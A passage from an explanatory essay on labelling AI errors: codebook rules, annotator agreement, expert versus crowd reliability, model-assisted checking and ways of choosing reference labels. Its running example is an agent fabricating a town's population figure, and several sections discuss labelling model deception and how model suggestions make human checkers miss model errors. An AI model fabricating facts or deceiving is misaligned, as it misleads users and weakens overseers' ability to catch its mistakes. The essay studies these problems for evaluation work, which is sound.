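A codebook should also keep "cannot tell" separate from "both". The Birmingham researchers use "Mixed" when the agent and an outside system both contributed to a failure, and also when the evidence doesn't point to one main source. A developer would repair both parts in the first case but collect better logs in the second. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures were labeled "Mixed", so the ambiguity affects few of their results. Their rule for missing detail is more informative. If an annotator can tell that an outside system was responsible but not how it failed, the failure gets a general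 label for outside causes. About 6% of the GitHub failures have that label.

### A rule for the root cause

Birmingham annotators choose the stage where the defect responsible for the failure entered the run. If the evidence doesn't show this, they choose the stage where the problem first became visible. An agent that misunderstands the goal and eventually gives a wrong answer counts as failing at the goal-setting stage, while one that does everything correctly until it writes up the result counts as failing at the final stage.

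The rule settles many cases, but not the one about the town's population. The defect could have entered during execution, when the agent failed to react to the empty search, or in the final answer, when it wrote the invented number. Stage had the lowest kappa on the failures from papers, perhaps because a paper's short description often leaves out where the defect entered.

Even when everyone applies a rule identically, the labels may reflect a convention instead of a cause. For instance, TraceElephant's definition shifts the blame in the town example to the second agent, although the run is the same. If a team reports that most failures begin in execution, that result is partly due to its decision to label where each failure begins.

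There is still a good case for conventions. When several faults were each necessary for a failure, the trace may contain no single cause, and asking annotators to use their judgement would add disagreement without adding knowledge. A shared rule at least lets a team compare this month's failures with last month's. The danger is that the team will treat the label as a finding about what would have prevented the failure.

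One way to test a causal label is to check whether it predicts where developers fixed the failure. The Birmingham researchers inspected 50 failures from the largest group in their data and found a visible fix for 17. They had blamed ten of these failures on outside systems, and all ten were fixed outside the agent. Of the seven they had blamed on the agent, four were fixed in the agent and three in configuration, the surrounding framework or documentation. These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the test is partly circular because the annotators could use descriptions of fixes as evidence when they chose their labels.

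Agreement among annotators can't replace such a test. Cemri and colleagues accept a new taxonomy only after model annotators apply it consistently, but they state that consistency doesn't certify its categories as correct. On TRAIL, for example, they found that after one round of discussion, pairs of models had kappas of 0.59 to 0.79 with each other on the 20 detailed categories, but each model's kappa with the human experts was only 0.30 to 0.33.

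### What merging categories costs

If annotators keep confusing two categories, a team can merge them. Suppose Mara and Tom label 100 errors, and each chooses "fabrication" 40 times, "misreading" 40 times and "missing check" 20 times. They disagree on 20 errors, and each time one chooses "fabrication" and the other "misreading".

| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 80% | 0.69 |
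| Fabrication and misreading merged | 100% | 1.00 |
| Misreading and missing check merged | 80% | 0.58 |

Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, but here it lowers kappa when Mara and Tom could already tell the merged categories apart, because chance agreement rises while raw agreement stays the same.

Zou and colleagues found that merging categories can also create new confusion. They merged some categories in each of their four taxonomies and measured overlap by how often GPT-4o assigned high confidence to more than one category for the same error. Overlap fell in three taxonomies but rose in the fourth, where they had combined spelling, contraction and capitalisation into "single-word level error". The old categories were distinct, but the merged one overlaps with pronoun errors, since the mistake in "Her went to the store" is also an error in a single word.

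Merging categories loses information even when it raises agreement. In the Birmingham data, more than half of all failures belong to one combination of stage and capability, carrying out an action during execution. Outside systems were responsible for 61% of the GitHub failures in that group, and the agent for 39%. If the codebook had only one category for failed actions, annotators might agree on it almost perfectly, but a developer wouldn't know whether to examine the agent or the service it called.

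If annotators record fine categories, a team can merge them later and publish agreement at both levels of detail, as Pitre and colleagues did. Splitting a broad category later would mean reading the traces again.

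## Do experts label errors more reliably?

Annotators have to notice a mistake before they can use a codebook to label it. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a child twice the safe dose of a painkiller and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. A pharmacist would probably catch the dose. Someone who has applied the codebook for weeks would know whether to record "factual error" or "unsafe advice". Someone who has read hundreds of chatbot answers would think to look up the guideline.

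Any of these people might appear in a paper as an "expert", and comparisons between experts and other annotators usually change several things at once, as the studies of deception labels did. Expertise can also affect agreement and accuracy differently. Practice with a codebook should make people's labels more alike whether or not the codebook is right, while knowledge of the subject lets them see more errors and gives them more to disagree about.

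### Crowd workers and professional translators

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) came close to isolating the effect of subject knowledge. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each language pair had ten versions of the same news texts, two or three translated by people and the rest by machines. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers gave their highest average score to a machine translation and ranked one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine ones and put the crowd's favourite seventh.

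The crowd's averages for those ten versions all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so its ranking depended on tiny differences. Each passage had one crowd rating and three professional ones, which makes the professional averages steadier but can't explain why the crowd was so much more generous. For English to German, the crowd gave the weakest machine 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. Crowd workers also seemed to prefer literal wording. They ranked a correct but deliberately free German translation behind two machines, while the professionals ranked it ahead of every machine.

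There is no definitive standard for translation quality, and professionals may favour work that resembles their own. But two separate groups of professionals, one of which marked individual errors under MQM, ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Their scores for single passages correlated at only about 0.5, so the professionals largely agreed on how to rank whole systems but much less on particular passages. Annotators trained in MQM also differed from one another. For Chinese to English, the strictest annotator's average penalty was 1.8 times the most lenient one's. For English to German, one annotator often used the category for awkward style and another rarely did.

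*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers also gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did. The crowd workers changed very little when they could correct the text. The suggested reason is that people who don't know how to improve a translation tend to accept it.

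Individual crowd workers are often inconsistent as well as lenient. On political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed less with human coders than language models did. Taking the majority vote of several workers can remove much of this noise, but not a mistake that most of them share. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47, but a specialist who labelled 120 of the same items had a kappa of 0.73 with the crowd's majority choice.

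### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a shared mistake of that kind. They had models answer requests in a cautious tone, in an assertive tone, or with no instruction about tone. Several crowd workers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers pooled these labels and also checked up to about 60 answers per tone themselves.

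| Tone of the answers | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowd reported was real, it caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 21% in ordinary answers and 57% in cautious ones. The researchers' figures for ordinary and assertive answers differ by only about two answers, so the models may not have made more mistakes when they sounded sure of themselves, but the crowd noticed fewer of them. The researchers knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to check, but neither point explains why the crowd's count halved between ordinary and assertive answers.

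Measuring agreement among the crowd workers would not have exposed the problem. In an earlier round with the same error types, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 (AC1), which Hosking and colleagues call good, but they agreed partly because they had overlooked the same errors.

The crowd also reported errors that weren't there. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong request, people marked more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an overall impression of an answer and let it influence every other judgement.

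### Errors that are hard for the annotator to see

The models in that experiment date from 2023, and an attentive person with a search engine could have caught most of their factual errors. Checking code can be harder, even for programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged model-written statements about what must be true when a function finishes. An incorrect statement might be that a function for removing duplicates always returns a shorter list, which is false if the list had no duplicates. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

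At these rates, programmers would report many false errors as well as miss real ones. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong. A typical programmer would reject about 5 of those 10 and about 23 of the 90 correct ones, so more than four in five of the reported errors would be false alarms. Two such programmers working independently would agree on about half of the incorrect statements, as often as if each had tossed a coin.

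One remedy is to give annotators the knowledge they lack, as *ProcessBench* did with reference solutions. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded a model's answers to questions about statutes, using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and they write that the task didn't require specialised legal expertise. The law students in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* agreed less, but they also had to name the kind of error. However, a supplied answer makes people agree even when it is wrong, and some of the physics benchmark's reference answers were wrong.

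The evidence that expertise makes labels more reliable is weakest for experience with models. The MP-Bench experts had years of experience in AI and still often marked different steps. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when code was labeled as model-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more untidy code. Those who trusted it less expected code that would pass the tests but still be logically wrong. Two reviewers with these different expectations would probably report different errors in the same file.

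### Does help from a model raise accuracy?

If people can't find the errors alone, a team can have a model point them out, but whether this helps depends on what the model shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had crowd workers check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some worked alone, while others saw some or all of an AI fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

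People who worked alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With only search results and quotations, accuracy was 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first gain was statistically significant, so the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong, because they followed the verdict in both cases.

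Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar exchange on a much larger scale. Their 416 raters came from an online pool of people who do AI-related tasks. They judged 3,957 items, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. In one condition, they saw up to three answers suggested by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted. Scaled to 1,000 items, the published percentages work out like this:

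| | People alone | People with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, people right | 498 | 546 |
| Model right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Model wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Model wrong, people wrong | 220 | 276 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

With suggestions, people made 48 fewer mistakes where the model was right and caught 56 fewer of the model's mistakes. Their total accuracy barely changed, but their errors overlapped much more with the model's. Someone who used these people to check Sonnet would have lost nearly half of the corrections. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on agents' plans that were unsafe and described in detail.

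The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. But one result from a test of lie detection suggests that the explanations themselves misled people. When the model's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one, while random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Nothing on the screen showed which answer the model preferred.

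Suggestions don't always make people worse at catching a model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues recruited only lay raters and note that specialists might do better, particularly on graduate-level questions.

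There is less evidence about specialists. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written code reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, apparently because the reviews drew their attention to what the model had flagged. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts checked 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in model-written proofs, while seeing the judge's analysis. They rejected three, for which the judge had compared the proofs with a longer human one and wrongly concluded that they left out a necessary case. Experts can evidently overrule a plausible analysis, but no group checked the proofs without it, so the 26 confirmed errors don't show how many errors experts would have found on their own.

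These results make it more plausible that annotators' deference to the model explains some of the high agreement in studies such as *Failure as a Process*, where annotators started from a model's draft. A team can reduce this deference by collecting each annotator's first label before showing them the model's opinion, or by showing them only the evidence.

Another approach is to collect labels from people and models separately, then choose which to use. Jain and colleagues accepted an AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had seen only the evidence. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Across Shi and colleagues' eight datasets, however, even the best routing rule in each of 260 set-ups was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the better source, because confidence scores didn't identify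 the items where people would do better.

Practice may matter more than any of these aids. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of crowd workers, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers leaving or people remembering sentences, since both rounds used the same set. After this improvement, showing the evidence no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

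### How far specialists agree with each other

Physicians provide the largest body of evidence. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models' answers to health questions against written criteria, and physicians judged whether answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is roughly 0.38 across all criteria.

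Two physicians agreed somewhat more closely in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, with a kappa of 0.51 on 911 items. Their F1, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.76. HealthBench's physicians scored 0.73 against one another on a set of cases the two benchmarks share. Neither result reaches even Krippendorff's lower threshold, although the criteria were written down and each question had only two possible answers.

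Missing information matters more to disagreement among HealthBench's physicians than how strict or lenient each one is. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the message was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, presumably because they could agree that the evidence was unsettled and that a good answer should admit it. Differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

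That pattern is evidence against the idea that doctors disagree mainly because medicine is hard. But the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't distinguish a considered difference of opinion from a judgement the same doctor would have reversed a week later. They also found no benefit from doctors grading within their own specialty, but they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had graded, so they may have missed a real benefit.

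Specialists can also agree almost completely when there are few bad outputs to identify. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a model's summaries of legal issues on five-point scales and were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time. Nearly all the ratings were high, so this agreement is little evidence of whether the two would recognise the same bad summary.

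### Three psychiatrists

The best evidence that experts disagree for substantive reasons comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers asked experts why they disagreed. Three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries" (how clearly a response conveys the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening.

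When rating boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because either had misread the responses. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

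Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement can't reconcile. The interviews support this for boundaries, but other parts of the argument are weaker. The paper presents the strict psychiatrist's scores as a coherent outlook, partly because this person also gave the highest scores for potential harm, about 4.7 out of 5. But the paper describes 5 as the best score on every quality, which would mean that the strict psychiatrist saw the least harm. People interviewed afterwards may also describe their scoring as more principled than it was.

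Raters can sometimes agree well on mental health material. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters followed models through long exchanges with a user whose delusions grew worse. The intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the stage of recognition a model had reached, but only 0.51 for how the model interpreted the situation. Stages are easier to tell apart when the models' behaviour changes a great deal. For models that never left the first stage, alpha was around or below zero even though the raters agreed on them most, because alpha can be low when the labels hardly vary. The same effect will have lowered some of the psychiatrists' figures. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose which therapy-style response they preferred and agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.12.

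The translators, and the researchers who checked assertive answers, noticed errors that crowd workers missed, which is a strong reason to hire people who know the subject to label errors of that sort. But whether a response sets adequate boundaries depends on what the standard should be, and knowing more psychiatry may not help two psychiatrists agree on that. A team could still get nearly perfect agreement by adopting the stricter psychiatrist's rule. Anyone who can read could then apply it, and the psychiatrists would use their expertise to decide whether it is the right rule.

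## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

The three psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because they held models to different standards, so rereading the responses wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. Other disagreements disappear when someone rereads the trace. A team that confuses the two kinds may choose the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low-agreement labels as careless work and refused to pay for them. Widespread low agreement more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or the items lacked the information needed to label them.

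### A test for each source of disagreement

Mara called the error in the town example a fabrication, and Tom called it a missing check. At least four things could have caused this disagreement, and each requires a different test.

| Source | How it could arise in the town example | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Tom scrolls past the empty search result | Tom labels the run again a month later without seeing his first answer | He changes his label |
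| A vague codebook | The rules don't say whether an approval counts as a check | The team adds a rule, and both label new runs | They agree on the new runs |
| Missing information | The trace doesn't show whether the second agent could search | Both see the second agent's tools and inputs | Their labels converge |
| Two categories fit | One agent invents a figure and the other approves it unchecked | Both may choose every label that applies | Both choose both labels |

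Researchers use conflicting names for these sources of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues call a gap in the instructions "ambiguity" and a gap in the item "impossibility". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "ambiguity" for missing context and "vagueness" for a poorly defined concept. Researchers who attribute disagreement to "ambiguous" items could therefore mean that either the codebook or the traces need work.

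None of the tests is conclusive. Tom might change his label because he made a mistake the first time, or because he finds the two labels equally good and picks one almost at random. Having several annotators relabel a whole batch helps separate these explanations, since mistakes should be scattered across the items, while a borderline item should lead several annotators to change their labels. Extra context can sway annotators as well as inform them, particularly if it includes someone else's verdict. Annotators who are allowed to choose several labels may tick doubtful ones to be safe.

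A new rule can produce agreement by changing what the label means. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get high agreement. The researchers ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Before concluding that a rule has removed vagueness, a team should ask the annotators whether it captures what they had been trying to label.

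### What people do with their own old labels

Few teams have annotators label the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. Cost is one reason. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that longer annotation work can make people careless or lower their standards, so a second round may cause some of the mistakes it is meant to detect.

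In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense.

The annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 labels and reasons (89%). After the researchers removed the ones that the annotators who wrote them had rejected, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 and the average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes therefore explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The pairs came from a collection that earlier annotators had found contentious, so ordinary data would probably show less lasting disagreement.

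One pair of sentences shows how hard it is to define a mistake. The first says that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second followed from the first, but later rejected that label, as did everyone else. Two chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted this label. The fourth chose "contradiction" and later withdrew it, although two other annotators found the reason convincing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count "contradiction" as an error because the annotator who chose it withdrew it, but the label would have been kept if the other annotators' votes had decided. The annotator may also have made no slip at first and been persuaded later by reading the others' reasons.

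In other tasks, annotators disagree with one another but are individually consistent over time. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of model responses on a five-point scale. Alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that the annotators have lasting differences in standards, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

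A team can also check its existing labels for signs of careless work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators who judged the sentiment of political texts in Setswana. In every batch, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the researchers attribute to indirect criticism that reads like a statement of fact. In batches five to seven, kappa fell because confusion increased across all pairs of labels, which looks more like inattention. If annotators consistently confuse the same two labels, fatigue is an unlikely cause, but the confusion could still come from a codebook that doesn't explain how the labels differ.

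### One correct label or several

Most methods for cleaning up labels rest on three premises:

1. The evidence and the codebook give each item exactly one correct label.
2. An annotator who chooses a different label has made a mistake.
3. Different people make different mistakes, so combining their labels removes most of them.

If these hold, disagreement is noise. The opposing view, often called perspectivism, starts from other premises:

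1. Some items support several defensible labels.
2. An annotator's choice among them reflects lasting differences in experience, values or interpretation.
3. People who use the labels need to know about those differences, so reducing them to one label discards information.

The single-truth view works well for the basic facts of the town example. The search returned nothing and the agent stated a number, so anyone who denies either fact has misread the trace. The view works badly for the kind of error, because "fabrication" and "missing check" both fit. But this doesn't establish perspectivism's second premise, since Mara and Tom could accept both labels without having different values.

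The case for perspectivism is stronger when annotators rate severity. Mara and Tom disagreed partly because they imagined different users, and the codebook could resolve that by specifying the user. They might still disagree about how much a wrong figure harms a planner without either having misread anything.

Neither a majority vote nor a perspectivist approach, which keeps the full distribution of labels, can establish whether a model intended to deceive. If deception requires the model to have represented its claim as false, there may be one correct answer, but annotators can't determine it from the trace. Suppose 14 of 20 annotators label an error "deception". A majority vote would record the error as deception. A perspectivist would keep the 70%, which is the share of annotators who chose that label, not the probability that the model was deceptive.

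Perspectivism owes much of its appeal to subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. In such tasks, the annotators' reactions are part of what researchers want to measure, and discarding a minority's labels may hide that a group is offended. This reason for keeping minority labels doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether a search returned a result.

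Supporters can also point to less personal tasks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite a study in which 50 crowd workers labelled each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and still disagreed in ways that noise couldn't explain. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes similar evidence from labelling parts of speech, where people disagreed systematically about particular constructions. So disagreement can reveal that two technical categories overlap, but that doesn't mean every view of a technical failure deserves equal weight. If a database engineer and a newcomer disagree about why a query failed, the newcomer may not know what the error message means.

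Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale, with facts that anyone can observe at one end, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement about these facts is noise. In the middle are patterns that a codebook can define but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as what an unclear image shows. At the other end are judgements that draw on personal beliefs. Most kinds of model error belong in the middle, though severity is closer to the personal end. Kraus and Kroll would remove as much noise as possible, then preserve the remaining disagreement in the middle and at the personal end. For technical diagnosis, it seems wiser to check first whether an annotator missed evidence, because a developer has to act on the label and some explanations of a failure are false.

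### How much disagreement comes from the task?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a task is better described by one correct label per item or by a personal correct label for each annotator. In the first version of its model, a label depends on the item's correct label and difficulty, and on the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing lapses such as fatigue. In the second, each annotator's correct label is the shared one plus a stable personal difference.

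In the test, annotators judge one another's labels. If their acceptance of a label depends mostly on the item, some items are hard for everyone, and it is reasonable to assume that each item has a single correct label. If it depends mostly on the people, and on which pairs of people understand each other, interpretations probably differ. Chew and colleagues applied the test to the *VariErr* judgements and concluded that personal interpretation explains them better than item difficulty does.

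The results give only limited support to that conclusion. The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between the people who wrote the labels, and 0.23 between particular pairs of writer and judge. The researchers say the clearest sign of personal interpretation would be writer and pair variances far larger than the item variance, but both were much smaller. The variance between judges was large, but it comes from only four people and may reflect differences in how strict they were. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own labels, which they may have rated more generously. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can also agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

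In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how many of a model's labelling errors come from ambiguity in the task. They used four educational tasks with ordered grades, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. Two graduate students labelled a small sample from each task, using the same instructions as the models. The researchers compared the students' and models' labels with existing reference labels. They treated a difference of one grade as a blurred boundary between grades, and a larger difference as a misunderstanding of the concept.

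For each type of error, they combine the human error rate h and the model's error rate m:

errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

The remaining errors count as the model's own. If people are wrong on 20% of items and the model on 40%, the task accounts for 13.3 points of the model's error rate and the model itself for 26.7. Xu and colleagues found that the task's part changed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and the more accurate GPT-5. They concluded that improving a model mostly reduces its own errors, while the errors due to ambiguity remain.

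The formula itself produces much of that result. If the error rate of the model in the example falls from 40% to 30%, the task's part falls only from 13.3 to 12 points, so the formula attributes 8.7 of the 10 points to a reduction in the model's own errors. It would give the same split if the model had improved only on the items that confused people, because it uses only overall error rates. The method also assumes that the students departed from the reference labels because the task was ambiguous, but some of those departures may have been slips. Comparing errors item by item and having the students recheck their labels would give a better estimate.

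### Estimating correct labels with Dawid and Skene's method

Teams that accept the single-truth view often want to give more weight to reliable annotators, but they don't know who is reliable without the correct labels. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both together:

1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and count how often each annotator wrote each label for each correct one. These counts form the annotator's confusion table.
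3. Use the tables to calculate how likely each label is for each item.
4. Recalculate the tables, using these probabilities as weights, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures settle.

Suppose Mara, Tom and a third annotator, Ana, label 20 errors as either "fabrication" or "reasoning slip". The majority chooses "fabrication" for ten.

| Mara | Tom | Ana | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication | 5 |
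| Fabrication | Fabrication | Reasoning slip | 2 |
| Fabrication | Reasoning slip | Fabrication | 2 |
| Reasoning slip | Fabrication | Fabrication | 1 |

The other ten errors have the same pattern with the two labels swapped. Mara matches the majority on nine of the ten errors in each category, and Tom and Ana each match it on eight. According to these first confusion tables, Mara labels a real fabrication correctly with probability 0.9 and calls it a reasoning slip with probability 0.1. For Tom and Ana, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

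Now take the error in the table's last row. Half of the provisional labels are "fabrication", so each category starts at 0.5:

fabrication: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032

reasoning slip: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018

The probability of fabrication is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.018), or 64%, compared with 100% under the majority vote. In the next round, this error counts as 0.64 of a fabrication and 0.36 of a reasoning slip, and the estimated accuracy of Tom and Ana falls to about 76%. Once the estimates stop changing, Mara's accuracy is about 95% and theirs is 72%. The probability that the error is a reasoning slip is now 72%, so Mara's label outweighs the other two.

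Mara gets this weight because she agrees with each colleague on 14 of the 20 errors, while they agree with each other on only 12. With real data, a difference of two errors would be far too small to rely on.

The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, as does the equation that links agreement to accuracy. If annotators share a bias, the method can identify the wrong person as unreliable. Suppose Mara, Tom and Ana label 100 answers as "fabrication" or "fine". Forty contain invented figures, 40 contain none, and everyone labels these 80 correctly. The other 20 contain correctly calculated totals. Mara checks the sums and labels these answers "fine", but Tom and Ana label them "fabrication" because the totals don't appear in any tool result.

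The majority vote labels all 20 totals as fabrications. This makes Tom's and Ana's confusion tables perfect, while Mara appears to have missed 20 of 60 fabrications. The next calculation gives each total a 100% probability of being a fabrication, and later calculations don't change this. The method rates Tom and Ana as 100% accurate and Mara as 80% accurate, the reverse of their true accuracies. Items with known labels would expose the problem only if they included correct totals. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that test items should represent the whole concept.

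Dawid and Skene's method also assumes one correct label per item. If "fabrication" and "missing check" both fit, the method will still favour one and treat the other as the annotator's mistake.

### Choosing a reference label

Suppose ten people may each choose only one label for the run about the town. Six choose "fabrication" and four choose "missing check". A model judge that answers "missing check" would get a different score depending on how a team turned these votes into a reference label.

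| Method | Reference label | Score for "missing check" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Fabrication | None | Discards a label that also fits |
| Adjudication | Whatever the adjudicator decides | Depends on the decision | One reading replaces ten |
| Full distribution | 60% fabrication, 40% missing check | Partial | Needs many annotators |
| Any defensible label | Either | Full | May accept slips |

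Majority voting suits clear questions on which people make occasional, independent mistakes. Adjudication is better when the evidence can show which label is right, because the adjudicator can side with one person who noticed something that nine others missed. It is also the only one of the four methods that can record why a label was chosen. But if annotators disagree about which standard to apply, the adjudicator can only impose one of them.

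Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves the difference between a six-to-four vote and a unanimous one. MP-Bench does something similar when it ranks steps by how many experts marked them. But with ten annotators, the 95% interval around 60% runs from roughly 30% to 90%. Long traces take about half an hour each to read, so ten readings of one would take about five hours. Annotators' careless mistakes also get counted as opinions unless someone removes them first.

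Accepting any defensible label is fairest when several categories fit, but it makes a lucky guess more likely. With four categories, accepting two raises a random guesser's expected score from 25% to 50%. The team also has to decide which labels are defensible. It could require an annotator to uphold the label on a second reading, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, or require the annotator's colleagues to accept the reason for it.

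Votes may also fail to show which labels people would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the answers a person considers reasonable from the one they give when forced to choose. Suppose 100 people read a trace and answer yes or no to "Is this deception?" Thirty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 40 think both are reasonable. If 10 of those 40 choose "yes", the recorded result is 40% yes, although 70% would accept that answer. The result would also be 40% if 40 people accepted only "yes" and 60 accepted only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases.

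This can affect which model a team chooses as its judge. The researchers compared five models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the most common human rating best. But each person could choose only one rating, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how many of those who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. If 30% would have, Mistral Small made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment 84% of the time, compared with 55% for Sonnet. If 20% or fewer would have, Sonnet remained the better choice. The case study shows that a team can end up with a much worse judge by choosing the model that best matches the most common rating, but it doesn't establish that this happened here, because nobody had measured the real share.

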